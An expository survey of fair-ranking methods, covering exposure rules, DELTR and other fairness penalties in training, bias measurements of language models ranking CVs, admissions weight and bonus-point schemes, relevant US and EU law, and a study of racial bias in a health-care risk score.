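Any strict order puts one of two equally good people ahead of the other. A lottery can give them equal chances beforehand, so a fixed order is worse in one respect, because it favours the same person every time. But Ghosh and colleagues objected to limits on expected numbers because fairness on average does not make each list fair, and the same objection applies to lotteries. Fang and colleagues conclude that exposure rules are best suited to repeated rankings, such as product or music search, and that fairness within a single ranking may matter more for university applicants.

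Single lists can be very lopsided under such rules. Suppose a committee selects the first four applicants and ignores their order, so the first four places count fully and the rest not at all. Tossing a fair coin to choose either four members of A or four members of B gives both groups equal expected exposure, although every selection excludes one group entirely. The linear programme would rule out this lottery only because its average utility is 322, lower than the 340 from always choosing A1, A2, B1 and B2, which also gives equal exposure. An employer who wants both groups in every selection needs a constraint on each list.

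### Merit taken from the score

Proportional exposure assumes that the score measures what people deserve. If the committee used only coursework, where B is slightly ahead on average, B would have to start 52% of the time instead of 3%. The algorithm cannot determine which figure is right. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) simulated evaluators who increasingly marked down one group. The gap in exposure grew under most ranking methods but stayed small under one that estimated each evaluator's bias and corrected for it.

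Biega and colleagues accept that proportionality is unsuitable when people suspect bias in the scores but can't correct it. They recommend equal attention in that case.

Proportionality also depends on where the scale starts, a problem that unbiased scores would not solve. If the committee counted only points above a pass mark of 50, the mean scores would be 36 and 20 instead of 86 and 70. The order of the applicants and the gaps between them would stay the same, but proportional exposure would now require A to have 1.8 times as much exposure as B, which is almost exactly what the plain ranking already provides. The rule therefore makes sense only if zero means no merit and twice the score means twice the merit. A probability of relevance meets the first condition fairly well, but an exam mark often does not.

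### Exposure and what people gain from it

Candidates want jobs, sales or readers, and exposure is only a means to these. Fang and colleagues note that more exposure doesn't always bring more attention, and that its value can depend on timing, as with breaking news or a restaurant at lunchtime. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) therefore distributes estimated income instead of exposure. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* argues that on matching platforms such as dating sites, exposure in proportion to merit is at best a rough guide to whether people will keep using the service.

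The evidence on downsides has a similar gap. The experiments by Singh and Joachims, Biega and colleagues, and Diaz and colleagues used existing ratings or relevance labels with an assumed model of attention. *FARE* (2026) tested exposure targets for financial content, but no user saw the re-ranked lists, so its figures for lost engagement are also estimates from a model. LinkedIn's A/B test is much stronger evidence that re-ranking need not reduce use, although it tested group shares instead of exposure.

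Exposure rules, like LinkedIn's re-ranker, apply only to candidates the search has already retrieved. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) cites research finding that exposure depended more on getting into this set than on position within it.

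## DELTR and its successors: fairness as a term in the training loss

Singh and Joachims' linear programme corrects a ranking after a model has scored the candidates. A developer who trains the model can instead add the gap in exposure to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018) did this with DELTR in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*.

### Training on whole lists

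DELTR extends ListNet, a learning-to-rank method that compares whole lists instead of single scores or pairs. Comparing every possible order would take too long, so ListNet compares only each candidate's probability of coming first:

1. The model predicts a score s(i) for each candidate. In DELTR, this is a weighted sum of the candidate's features.
2. A formula turns the scores into first-place probabilities: P(i) = exp(s(i)) / sum over all j of exp(s(j)).
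3. The same formula turns the scores in the training data into target probabilities.
4. The loss is L = − sum over all i of P_target(i) × log P(i), which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.
5. The computer adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

If the ten applicants' scores are divided by 10 to keep the exponentials manageable, A1 has a 34% chance of coming first, B1 has 7.5% and B5 has 0.9%.

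### A penalty in one direction

DELTR uses the first-place probability as a candidate's exposure and averages it over each group. The new loss is:

L + γ × max(0, average exposure of A − average exposure of B)²

The weight γ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for more equal exposure. In the example, the averages are 16.5% for A and 3.5% for B. Suppose the model can respond only by adding the same bonus to every score in B. The bonus that minimises the loss is then:

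| γ | Bonus for B | First four places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | A1, A2, A3, A4 |
| 10 | 7.3 points | A1, A2, B1, A3 |
| 50 | 12.7 points | A1, B1, A2, B2 |
| 1,000 | 15.2 points | B1, A1, B2, A2 |

If B already has at least as much exposure as A, the penalty is zero and the model trains as usual. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2019) show this with 50 invented items in their paper on the FairSearch software, *A Tool For Fairness in Ranked Search Results*. Raising γ reduces the gap in exposure when all the protected items start at the bottom, but DELTR leaves them at the top if they all start there.

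DELTR can overcompensate in the sorted list that users see. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo conclude that it cannot, which holds for first-place probabilities. In the last row of the table, A is still slightly more likely to come first, but B1 is at the top of the sorted list. Under the usual logarithmic discount, B's average exposure in that list is 0.498 and A's is 0.410.

The right γ also depends on the data. In a list of several hundred people, each person's chance of coming first is tiny, and the squared difference is smaller still. The researchers therefore chose values from 3,000 to 50 million by comparing the sizes of the two parts of the loss.

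### Experts, engineers and law students

In the expert-search data, the task was to find experts on 60 topics among 1,092 people who had written to the World Wide Web Consortium's mailing lists. Women made up 10.5% of these people. The researchers added a bias to the training lists by placing male experts above equally expert women, and male non-experts above female non-experts.

The engineering dataset covered five years of students at one university, about 675 a year. The model predicted their first-year grades from school grades and admission tests. Women had lower test scores and lower university grades than men. Students from public schools also had lower test scores, but they did better at university than private-school students with the same scores. The third dataset was a sample of US law students.

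| Data and protected group | Model without the group label | Ordinary model with the label | DELTR with a large γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, women | Most accurate, nearly equal exposure | All women at the bottom | Close to the model without the label |
| Engineers, women | Slightly less accurate, more exposure for women | Accurate, but women too low | Nearly equal exposure, less accurate |
| Engineers, public schools | Among the worst on both | Among the best on both | Same as the ordinary model |
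| Law, women | Slightly less accurate | Large loss of exposure for women | As accurate as the model without the label |
| Law, Black students | Most accurate | All Black students at the bottom | More exposure, less accurate |

Leaving out the group label was thus one of the best choices for the experts and one of the worst for public-school students. DELTR did reasonably well in both cases, which is useful when nobody knows what kind of bias the data contain. Making the rankings fairer reduced accuracy only when the groups differed in the outcome being predicted.

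Zehlike and colleagues also report better trade-offs with DELTR than with FA\*IR. But they applied FA\*IR to rankings from the ordinary model with the label, which sometimes put a whole group last. They did not test it on rankings from the model without the label, which were often better.

They add a legal argument for acting during training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had thrown out test results after White firefighters outscored Black ones, but said that employers may consider racial impact while designing a test. The researchers compare re-ranking to throwing out the results, and training to designing the test. The comparison is weaker if the trained model uses race as an input, because the model still scores people partly by race.

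DELTR aims for equal exposure regardless of merit. Fair-PG-Rank, a later method by Singh and Joachims, penalises a group's shortfall in exposure relative to its merit. According to the survey by Zehlike and colleagues, Singh and Joachims tested the method on synthetic data in which one feature was unreliable for the minority group. The model relied less on that feature as they increased the weight of the penalty.

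### Pairwise fairness

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, measure whether a model ranks the good candidates in each group well, which equal exposure does not show. At Google, they measure how often an item that a user clicks ranks above one that the user ignores. This rate should be the same for both groups, among clicked items that held users' interest equally after the click.

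Suppose A1, A2, B1 and B2 would do well in the four places and the other applicants would not. Within each group, the plain ranking puts every suitable person above every unsuitable one. Between groups, suitable members of A rank above unsuitable members of B in all six pairs, but suitable members of B rank above unsuitable members of A in only one of six. Beutel and colleagues therefore measure pairs within and between groups separately. A bonus of just over 11 points for B would put all the pairs in the correct order, while making the first-place probabilities equal would take a bonus of 15.4 points.

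To keep position bias out of the clicks, the researchers chose two relevant items at random for a small share of requests, showed them in second and third place in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. The training penalty is the correlation between the clicked item's group and the model's margin in favour of that item.

They tested it on a live recommender system where the sensitive group made up about 0.2% of items. The table shows how much more often the model ranked the clicked item correctly when that item was outside the group.

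| Pairs compared | Original model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |

Overall use of the system stayed about the same in most live tests, though the sensitive group was too small to have changed it much. The gap closed partly because accuracy fell for the other items. The original model had ranked the sensitive group's items higher about as often as users preferred them, and the new model ranked them higher more often than that. Beutel and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for showing these items to the users who want them.

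Pairwise measures count every pair equally, so a mistake at places 1 and 2 matters no more than one at places 99 and 100.

### Fairness in the top K

Exposure gives more weight to high positions, but two groups can have equal average exposure even when one is missing from the top of the list. Suppose four members of group A each have a 12% chance of coming first, the fifth has 2%, and all five members of group B have 10%. Both groups average 10%, so DELTR's penalty is zero, yet the top four all belong to A.

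*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* counts exposure only for people in the top K but still divides each group's total by the size of the whole group. In this example, A's average becomes 9.6% and B's becomes zero. This measure is hard to train on because a small change in the model's weights usually moves nobody across the cut-off, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Sorting every list at every step is also slow.

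The method instead finds the cut-off score λ by minimising:

((K + ε)/N) × λ + (1/N) × sum over all i of max(0, s(i) − λ)

N is the number of candidates and ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ten applicants, K = 4 and ε = 0.5, raising λ by one point adds 0.45 to the first term and subtracts 0.1 from the second for each person above λ. The sum of the two terms therefore falls as λ rises while at least five people are above it, and grows once only four are. The minimum is at λ = 80, B1's score, and the four people above 80 are the top four.

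A smooth curve then replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a score exceeds λ. With a standard sigmoid, A4, who is two points above the cut-off, gets a weight of 0.88, B1 gets 0.50 and A5 gets 0.05.

This makes training a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The outer one chooses the model's weights to minimise the ranking loss plus C times the squared top-K gap. The inner one finds λ for each list, which depends on the weights. The researchers also smooth the inner problem and keep running averages so that each step needs only a sample of the data. They prove that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss, but this point may be neither the best solution nor a fair one. In practice, they also simplify the updates by ignoring how changing the weights alters who is in the top K.

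The experiments used film ratings, with groups such as horror films and other films. The table gives detailed results for C = 100,000. Unfairness is the absolute gap between the groups' top-K exposure.

| Method | NDCG, K = 100 | Unfairness, K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.591 | 0.0139 | 0.0069 | 0.0034 |
| Whole-list penalty | 0.589 | 0.0103 | 0.0063 | 0.0012 |
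| Top-K penalty | 0.585 | 0.0095 | 0.0042 | 0.0012 |
| DELTR | 0.566 | 0.0114 | 0.0042 | 0.0008 |

The top-K penalty had its largest advantage over the whole-list penalty at K = 100, where it cut unfairness by 39% and the whole-list penalty cut it by 9%. The two were equal at K = 200, which is unsurprising because 200 films are most of a 305-film test list. DELTR was as fair as the top-K penalty at K = 100 but less accurate, and removing DELTR's own penalty did not make it less fair there. The top-K method handles only two groups, and the experiments did not rank people.

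### New candidates and missing labels

A fairness penalty in training does not guarantee a fair result in later rankings, because the model learns one set of weights from past candidates and applies it to all later ones. With γ = 50, the model in the example learned a bonus of 12.7 points, which put two members of B in the top four. If next year's members of B all score 10 points lower, the same bonus will put only one of them in the top four, while a re-ranker with a 50% target would still select two. Re-ranking also makes its changes visible, as the survey by Zehlike and colleagues notes. Seeing what a training penalty changed requires training a second model without it.

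The usual argument for training a model to be fair is that re-ranking requires a group label for every new candidate, while a trained model may not. Beutel and colleagues could not re-rank because they knew the group of only a small percentage of items. But a model that uses the label as an input, as in the FairSearch example, loses this advantage. That is why wrong labels made DELTR's rankings less fair in the experiments by Olulana and colleagues.

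A model without the group label can improve fairness only by changing the weights on other features. Among the ten applicants, it could move weight from the test to coursework, and coursework alone would select A1, B1, B2 and A2. If every feature favoured A equally, moving weight between features would not help.

Developers can also change the input text. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a CV-scoring tool that was trained on gender-biased scores and reproduced the bias by picking up gender from the wording. Removing gendered words evened out the shares of women and men in a shortlist of 500 and improved the retrieval of suitable candidates.

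### Language models as rankers

Employers and search engines now use large language models to rank CVs and documents, often without further training, in which case there is no training loss to add a fairness penalty to. Measured disparities favour different groups depending on the model and the task.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of profiles that differed only in the name and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the models from 2024 to 2026 significantly favoured White-sounding or male names. Most favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant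 gap by race or gender.

These were yes-or-no decisions, and shortlisting can give a different result. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), language models scored and shortlisted anonymised CVs that still contained subtle social and cultural cues. Even with names removed, CVs associated with men ranked 0.79 to 1.15 places higher than those associated with women in all four ethnic groups, and those associated with Malay women ranked lowest.

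Hiring searches often use embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and match the closest ones. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compared results for masculine and feminine wording. In French, one model's two top tens had an overlap of 0.20, or about three shared results out of ten. A smaller version of that model had no overlap in French or German, while in Dutch the rankings did not change. Large changes do not always favour one sex, as another model moved French results by 162 places on average with almost no tilt towards either.

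Ordinary re-ranking for relevance does not seem to correct such imbalances. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) had six models, three of which wrote out their reasoning first, reorder the first 500 Wikipedia articles for each search. The fairness score measures how closely the groups' exposure in the top ten matches a target, with 1 for a perfect match. It stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 for every model, even as NDCG ranged from 0.25 to 1. The researchers call the results statistically equivalent, but their test allowed differences of up to 0.05, which is more than the full range of fairness scores they observed.

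Samuel and colleagues used neutral prompts, and Gao and colleagues kept one prompt throughout, so neither study measured the effect of adding a fairness instruction. Such an instruction would have to cover biases in both directions, because newer models often favour the groups that older ones put at a disadvantage. One of the instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) does this by warning against favouring candidates by race in either direction. A constraint-based re-ranker such as DetGreedy could also enforce group shares on a language model's finished list, if someone supplies the group labels.

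## Admissions formulas: new weights and published bonus points

Many schools and universities rank applicants by a simple formula, such as the mean of a test mark and a coursework mark. To make the ranking fairer, they can change how much each mark counts, or keep the weights and add a fixed number of points to disadvantaged applicants' scores. They can publish either correction, whereas applicants can't see how a fairness penalty changes a trained model.

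### Scores as lines

In *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes*, Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2019) proposed searching for the fair formula closest to the one already in use. The formula is a weighted sum of an applicant's marks, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The same formula applies to every applicant, and the algorithm uses group membership only to check whether the resulting top k meets limits on group shares.

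Let c be the weight of coursework and 1 − c the weight of the test. Each of the ten applicants' scores is then a straight line when plotted against c. B1's score is 70 + 20c and A4's is 90 − 16c, so the lines cross at c ≈ 0.556, and B1 is ahead of A4 when c is larger. The top four can change only where two lines cross, so the algorithm can check a finite number of crossings instead of every possible weight.

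| Weight of coursework | Top four | From B | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.556 | A1, A2, A3, A4 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.556 to 0.75 | A1, A2, A3, B1 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Above 0.75 | A1, A2, B1, B2 | 2 | 3.7% |

Sometimes no acceptable formula exists. If the committee is willing to move each weight by at most 0.05, coursework can count for no more than 0.55, and B gets no places. Cai considers such a failure useful because it shows an admissions officer that roughly equal weights don't meet the fairness target.

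New weights also change what the ranking rewards. They help B here because its members do as well as A's in coursework. To give B two places, the committee would have to count coursework more than three times as heavily as the test, and it would need a reason to think this weighting identifies good students. The utility loss can't provide that reason, because it is calculated on the assumption that the original equal weights are correct.

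### Choosing between fair formulas

Asudeh and colleagues minimise the angle between the old and new weights. Cai offers two other objectives, the first of which is to minimise the total change in the weights. To get one member of B into the top four, the coursework weight rises from 0.5 to 0.556 and the test weight falls by the same amount, for a total change of 0.111.

At exactly 0.556, however, A4 and B1 tie on 81.1 points, so there are two possible top fours, and only one includes B1. Cai counts a formula as fair if any of its top-k sets meets the limits, so the committee also has to break the tie in B1's favour. Rounding the weight down to 0.55 would undo the correction. Looking for the closest fair formula leads to this problem whenever the original is unfair, because the closest fair formula lies on the border between a fair and an unfair selection, where candidates tie.

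Cai's second objective is utility loss, measured with the original weights. Every coursework weight between 0.556 and 0.75 selects the same four people, so the loss is 0.6% throughout this range. The committee can therefore choose the midpoint, 0.653, and change it by almost 0.1 in either direction without affecting the selection. However, this midpoint is further from equal weights than a value near 0.556 would be.

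### Faster searches

For two marks, the algorithm by Asudeh and colleagues represents each candidate as a line and considers where each pair of lines crosses. With 7,214 people, there are 26 million pairs. With three marks, the lines become planes, and the worst-case time grows with the eighth power of the number of candidates, so doubling the pool multiplies that time by 256.

*Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection*, an earlier paper by Cai, avoids most of this work by processing only crossings between the lowest selected candidate and the highest unselected one. Other crossings don't change who is selected. For example, when B1 passes A3 at a coursework weight of 0.636, the order within the top four changes, but the same four candidates are selected. The algorithm stores selected and unselected candidates separately. When two candidates' lines cross at the cut-off, it swaps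 them and updates its count of selected candidates who are protected.

Even this becomes slow with many marks and a large k, so Cai uses an integer programme instead. Its unknowns are the weights, a cut-off score and a yes-or-no variable for whether each candidate is selected. Exactly k people must be selected, within the group limits. Selected candidates must score at least the cut-off, and the others at most the cut-off. No known method solves every such programme quickly, but commercial software often works well in practice.

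Cai tested the algorithms on the COMPAS data, with up to six attributes such as the number of prior offences, and on the marks of 384,977 applicants to India's engineering colleges. With two exam subjects and one protected group, the new geometric algorithm was over 40 times faster than the older one. With three subjects, the geometric algorithm was 4,222 times faster than the older one, and the integer programme was 3,598 times faster. Both were about 100,000 times faster on the six-attribute COMPAS data. In the comparisons with three or more attributes, the weights could move by only 0.01 or 0.001, because the older algorithm regularly ran out of time on larger searches. In tests with several protected groups, six attributes and a top 100, the geometric algorithm failed to finish 20 searches within 20 hours.

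Whether a fair formula exists nearby may matter more than how fast a computer finds it. Cai drew 50 random formulas for the COMPAS data and set limits on the numbers of African Americans, men and African-American men in the top 50. Forty-five of the formulas broke these limits.

| Largest change in any weight | Fair formula found | Average total change | Average utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2 of 45 | 0.025 | 0.03% |
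| 0.05 | 7 of 45 | 0.113 | 0.08% |
| 0.075 | 16 of 45 | 0.191 | 2.46% |

The averages are the lowest achievable and include only successful searches, so the small losses in the first two rows come from a few easy cases. For most of the formulas, no change of this size was enough. Random formulas may not resemble those that people design, so a real admissions office could have more or less success.

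The fair formulas also tend to only just meet the fairness limits. In a test with limits on a single group, African Americans could make up 40–60% of the selection, and the geometric algorithm's formulas gave them an average share of 59.8%.

### Worst cases, and what changed in October 2026

Ties can make it hard even to check whether a given formula is fair. With one protected group, a computer only has to find the smallest and largest number of group members who could fill the tied places, but with many overlapping groups, it may have to search through combinations of people.

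Cai proves that this problem is NP-hard when the number of groups is unlimited, even with two attributes. If everyone has the same score and the selection must include at least one member of every group, finding the smallest possible k is the same as the set cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The earlier paper proves that finding fair weights is NP-hard for one protected group when the number of attributes is unlimited.

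Cai's more precise lower bounds have lost much of their support. Under one of them, finding fair weights for three or more attributes takes time roughly proportional to at least the square of the number of candidates. This bound assumes that 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero, takes time roughly proportional to at least n². According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), people believed this largely because many had failed to find a faster method. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* with an algorithm whose running time grows as n^1.9992. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) soon gave a different one in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*.

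Another bound applies when the number of groups grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Under it, checking a formula cannot be much faster than trying every pair of tied people for k = 2, or every set of k for larger k. The bound for pairs assumes the orthogonal-vectors hypothesis. In the orthogonal-vectors problem, the task is to find one string from each of two lists of binary strings such that no position has a one in both. Cai turns each string into a candidate and each position into a group that may have at most one place. Two extra groups ensure that the selection takes one candidate from each list, so a permitted pair of candidates corresponds to a solution.

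The main reason to believe the orthogonal-vectors hypothesis was that it follows from the strong exponential time hypothesis, under which certain logic problems require nearly exhaustive search. The strong exponential time hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow explained on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This does not disprove the orthogonal-vectors hypothesis, because that hypothesis does not imply the strong exponential time hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams do not include it in their list of refuted hypotheses. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) studies the problem without relying on any hypothesis, but only for a restricted kind of computation. Cai's bound therefore depends on a conjecture that now has much weaker support.

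None of this makes fair weights easier to find. Cai's argument still shows that an almost linear algorithm for three attributes would solve 3SUM far faster than the new algorithms do.

Admissions offices are unlikely to meet the worst cases. Cai's method, like the exact algorithm by Celis and colleagues, only has to determine how many tied candidates to take from each combination of groups. If four places are left for tied candidates from four combinations, there are at most 35 possible splits. When the number of groups is fixed and k is small, Cai's algorithm checks a formula in time proportional to the size of the pool.

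### Bonus points

Gale and Marian (2023), in *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking*, leave the weights alone and add points for disadvantage:

new score = original score + sum over the attributes of bonus × attribute value

A yes-or-no attribute, such as low income, has a value of 1 or 0. For an attribute on a scale, such as the share of poor pupils at the applicant's school, applicants receive part of the bonus. An applicant with several disadvantages receives the points for each. Gale and Marian rule out negative bonuses because people would see them as penalties.

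They measure fairness by disparity, which is an attribute's average among the selected people minus its average in the whole pool. In the plain top four, B's disparity is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. With several attributes, the disparities form a vector. Its length, the square root of the sum of their squares, measures overall disparity and is zero when representation is proportional on every attribute.

| Bonus for B | Places for B | Disparity |
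|---|---|---|
| Below 2 points | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 to 11 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 11 to 19 | 2 | 0 |
| 19 to 30 | 3 | +0.25 |
| Above 30 | 4 | +0.50 |

The bonus never changes the order within a group, so for this pool a bonus of 15 points has the same effect as reserving two places for B. In a different pool, the same bonus could give B more or fewer places, as with the bonus that DELTR learned. But applicants can know the 15-point bonus in advance and work out their own scores.

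Bonus points can overshoot their goal. Paris gave extra points to disadvantaged pupils applying to its high schools, and social diversity improved overall. But policymakers had chosen the number of points somewhat arbitrarily, and at one school 83% of the pupils admitted came from low-income families, compared with a goal of 40%. Gale and Marian, who take the case from Fack and Grenet (2016), conclude that data should determine the number of points.

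### Finding the right number of points

Like exposure in the top K, disparity changes only when someone crosses the cut-off, so ordinary optimisation methods have no slope to follow. Gale and Marian use the disparity itself as a guide:

1. Start with random bonuses.
2. Draw a random sample of past applicants, add the current bonuses and select the top scorers.
3. Calculate the disparity for each attribute in the sample.
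4. Raise the bonus for each underrepresented group and lower it for each overrepresented one, in proportion to the disparity. Set any negative bonus to zero.
5. Repeat with smaller steps, then average the last 100 results and round them to the nearest half point.

If the ten applicants are the sample in every round, with a starting bonus of zero and a step size of 1, the bonus rises by half a point per round until B1 enters the top four, then by a quarter of a point per round. After about 40 rounds, it reaches 11 points and B2 enters, which brings the disparity to zero and stops the bonus from rising. Eleven points is at the very edge of the range that works, so B could lose a place if next year's marks change slightly. A bonus of 15 points would leave some room on both sides. In a large pool, the ranges are much narrower and this matters less.

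Gale and Marian prove that when the algorithm uses all the data, if replacing a selected person with an unselected one would reduce disparity, each step gives more extra points to the unselected person. This doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best bonuses. Sampling adds noise, but it makes the running time depend on the sample size rather than the number of applicants.

### Results from New York

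The main test used the records of about 80,000 seventh-graders in each of two school years. Gale and Marian ranked the students with a formula that several New York high schools had used, which weighted school grades at 55% and state test scores at 45%, and selected the top 5%. They set the bonus points using data from 2016–17 and tested them on data from 2017–18.

| Attribute | Bonus | Disparity before | Disparity after |
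|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1 | −0.240 | −0.010 |
| English learner | 11.5 | −0.105 | −0.017 |
| Economic need at the pupil's school | 12 | −0.179 | +0.005 |
| Special education | 12 | −0.191 | −0.028 |
| Overall | | 0.370 | 0.034 |

The bonuses reduced the overall disparity to 0.023 in the first year and worked almost as well in the second. NDCG was 0.957, so the correction had a moderate effect on the top of the ranking. Halving all the bonuses removed about half the disparity, so a school can choose a compromise simply by scaling the bonuses.

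A low-income English learner in special education, at a school where 80% of pupils are in economic need, would receive 34.1 extra points. Low income accounts for only one of those points, but the bonus for the school's level of need also reaches many low-income pupils. When Gale and Marian left school need out of a related test, the bonus for low income rose from 2 points to 5.

New York assigns pupils by matching their preferences with the schools' rankings, so a school can't know how far down its list it will go. Bonuses set for the top 5% worked less well for other cut-offs. Gale and Marian therefore offer a version that minimises disparity at many cut-offs at once, giving more weight to the top, as rKL does.

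The test ranked every pupil in the city with one formula and did not simulate which pupils apply to which schools. In Paris, the problem arose at individual schools. A bonus that balances the whole city could still be too large at a school that attracts many low-income applicants, even if data determine the number of points.

### Comparison with quotas and re-ranking

A single quota for all disadvantaged pupils, similar to the system New York mostly uses, reduced disparity less than bonus points did. Gale and Marian also compared their method with the multi-group version of FA\*IR. They used one district with 2,500 pupils because FA\*IR was too slow for the whole city. The overall disparity there was 0.320 before correction, 0.105 with FA\*IR and 0.007 with bonus points.

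The setup of this comparison favours bonus points. Because FA\*IR needs separate groups, the researchers had it protect only the three most disadvantaged combinations. FA\*IR also tolerates some shortfall, while the bonus algorithm directly targets zero disparity.

The approximate algorithm by Celis and colleagues did about as well as bonus points when its upper limits matched the group shares achieved with the bonuses. Both methods took around 30 seconds to select 5% of pupils, but Celis and colleagues' algorithm needed about half an hour to select 30%. It also has to run again for each new list, while a school can reuse its bonuses.

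Bonus points work less well with coarse scores. COMPAS sorts people into only ten score levels, so a small change in the bonus can move a large block of people past the cut-off. The bonuses still reduced racial disparity in that data, but the disparity varied sharply from one cut-off to the next.

### What US law allows

Cai argues that fair weights carry less legal risk than treating groups separately, and cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about firefighters whose test results were discarded. The Supreme Court held that an employer may discard results because of race only if it has strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact, which in employment law means unequal outcomes without sufficient business justification.

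The ruling also dealt with the weights, which were 60% for the written test and 40% for the oral test. The city pointed out that weights of 30% and 70% would have put some Black candidates in line for promotion. The Court replied that changing the weights might itself have been illegal. An employer therefore takes less legal risk if it uses past data to choose the weights and fixes them before anyone takes the test.

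The Court was referring to a rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 that bans employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end "race norming", in which employment offices reported how people had scored relative to others of their own race. The rule would forbid bonus points for B on a hiring test if B were defined by race or sex. It would also forbid the percentile method by Feldman and colleagues that the FA\*IR experiments used for comparison. It is less clear whether re-ranking search results, as LinkedIn does, counts as altering test results.

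The 1991 rule does not apply to university admissions, but other laws lead to a similar result. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's automatic 20-point bonus, on a 150-point scale, for applicants from underrepresented minorities. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if it bears on their character or abilities.

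Gale and Marian's New York bonuses don't use race. A selective high school in Virginia adopted a comparable policy, which considered low income, English-learner status, special education and attendance at an underrepresented school. The share of offers to Asian American applicants fell from 73% to 54%, and parents argued that this was the policy's purpose. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

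The federal government has since taken a stricter view of such policies. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, although employees can still sue under the statute. In July 2025, the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against using neutral-looking criteria as proxies for race or sex. The same objection can be made to searching for weights that meet a racial target, because the weights are chosen for their racial effect.

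### What EU law allows

EU law permits "positive action" for an underrepresented sex in employment, within limits set by the Court of Justice. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a German rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because employers still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified woman.

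If group B were women, these rulings might let an employer choose B1, with 80 points, over A4, with 82, if it judged the two about equally qualified and considered them individually. They would not support a bonus that automatically puts B2, with 75, ahead of A3, with 86. Employers have more freedom when drawing up shortlists. In *Badeck* (2000), the court accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in jobs where women were underrepresented.

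Employers also need group data to calculate a disparity, but EU data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin and health. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include many recruitment and admissions tools. The exception applies only if other data would not be enough and strict safeguards are in place. It covers only the use of the data, so the limits on positive action still apply to any bonus an employer bases on it.

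## A US health-care programme: selecting patients by a biased score

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a programme that selected patients by a risk score, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Hospitals can check their scores for bias more easily than admissions offices can, because medical records show how ill patients are whether or not a programme selects them, while admissions offices rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done.

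### A score that predicted cost

The programme gives patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This is expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who needs it most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The tool in the study used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and prompted doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th.

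Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

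The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5%, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. The researchers suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured patients, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also reduce the care Black patients receive.

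To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result should not be read as a forecast of what a better score would do, because the simulation used illnesses nobody could have known about in advance and gave no places to sick White patients who had also missed the cut-off.

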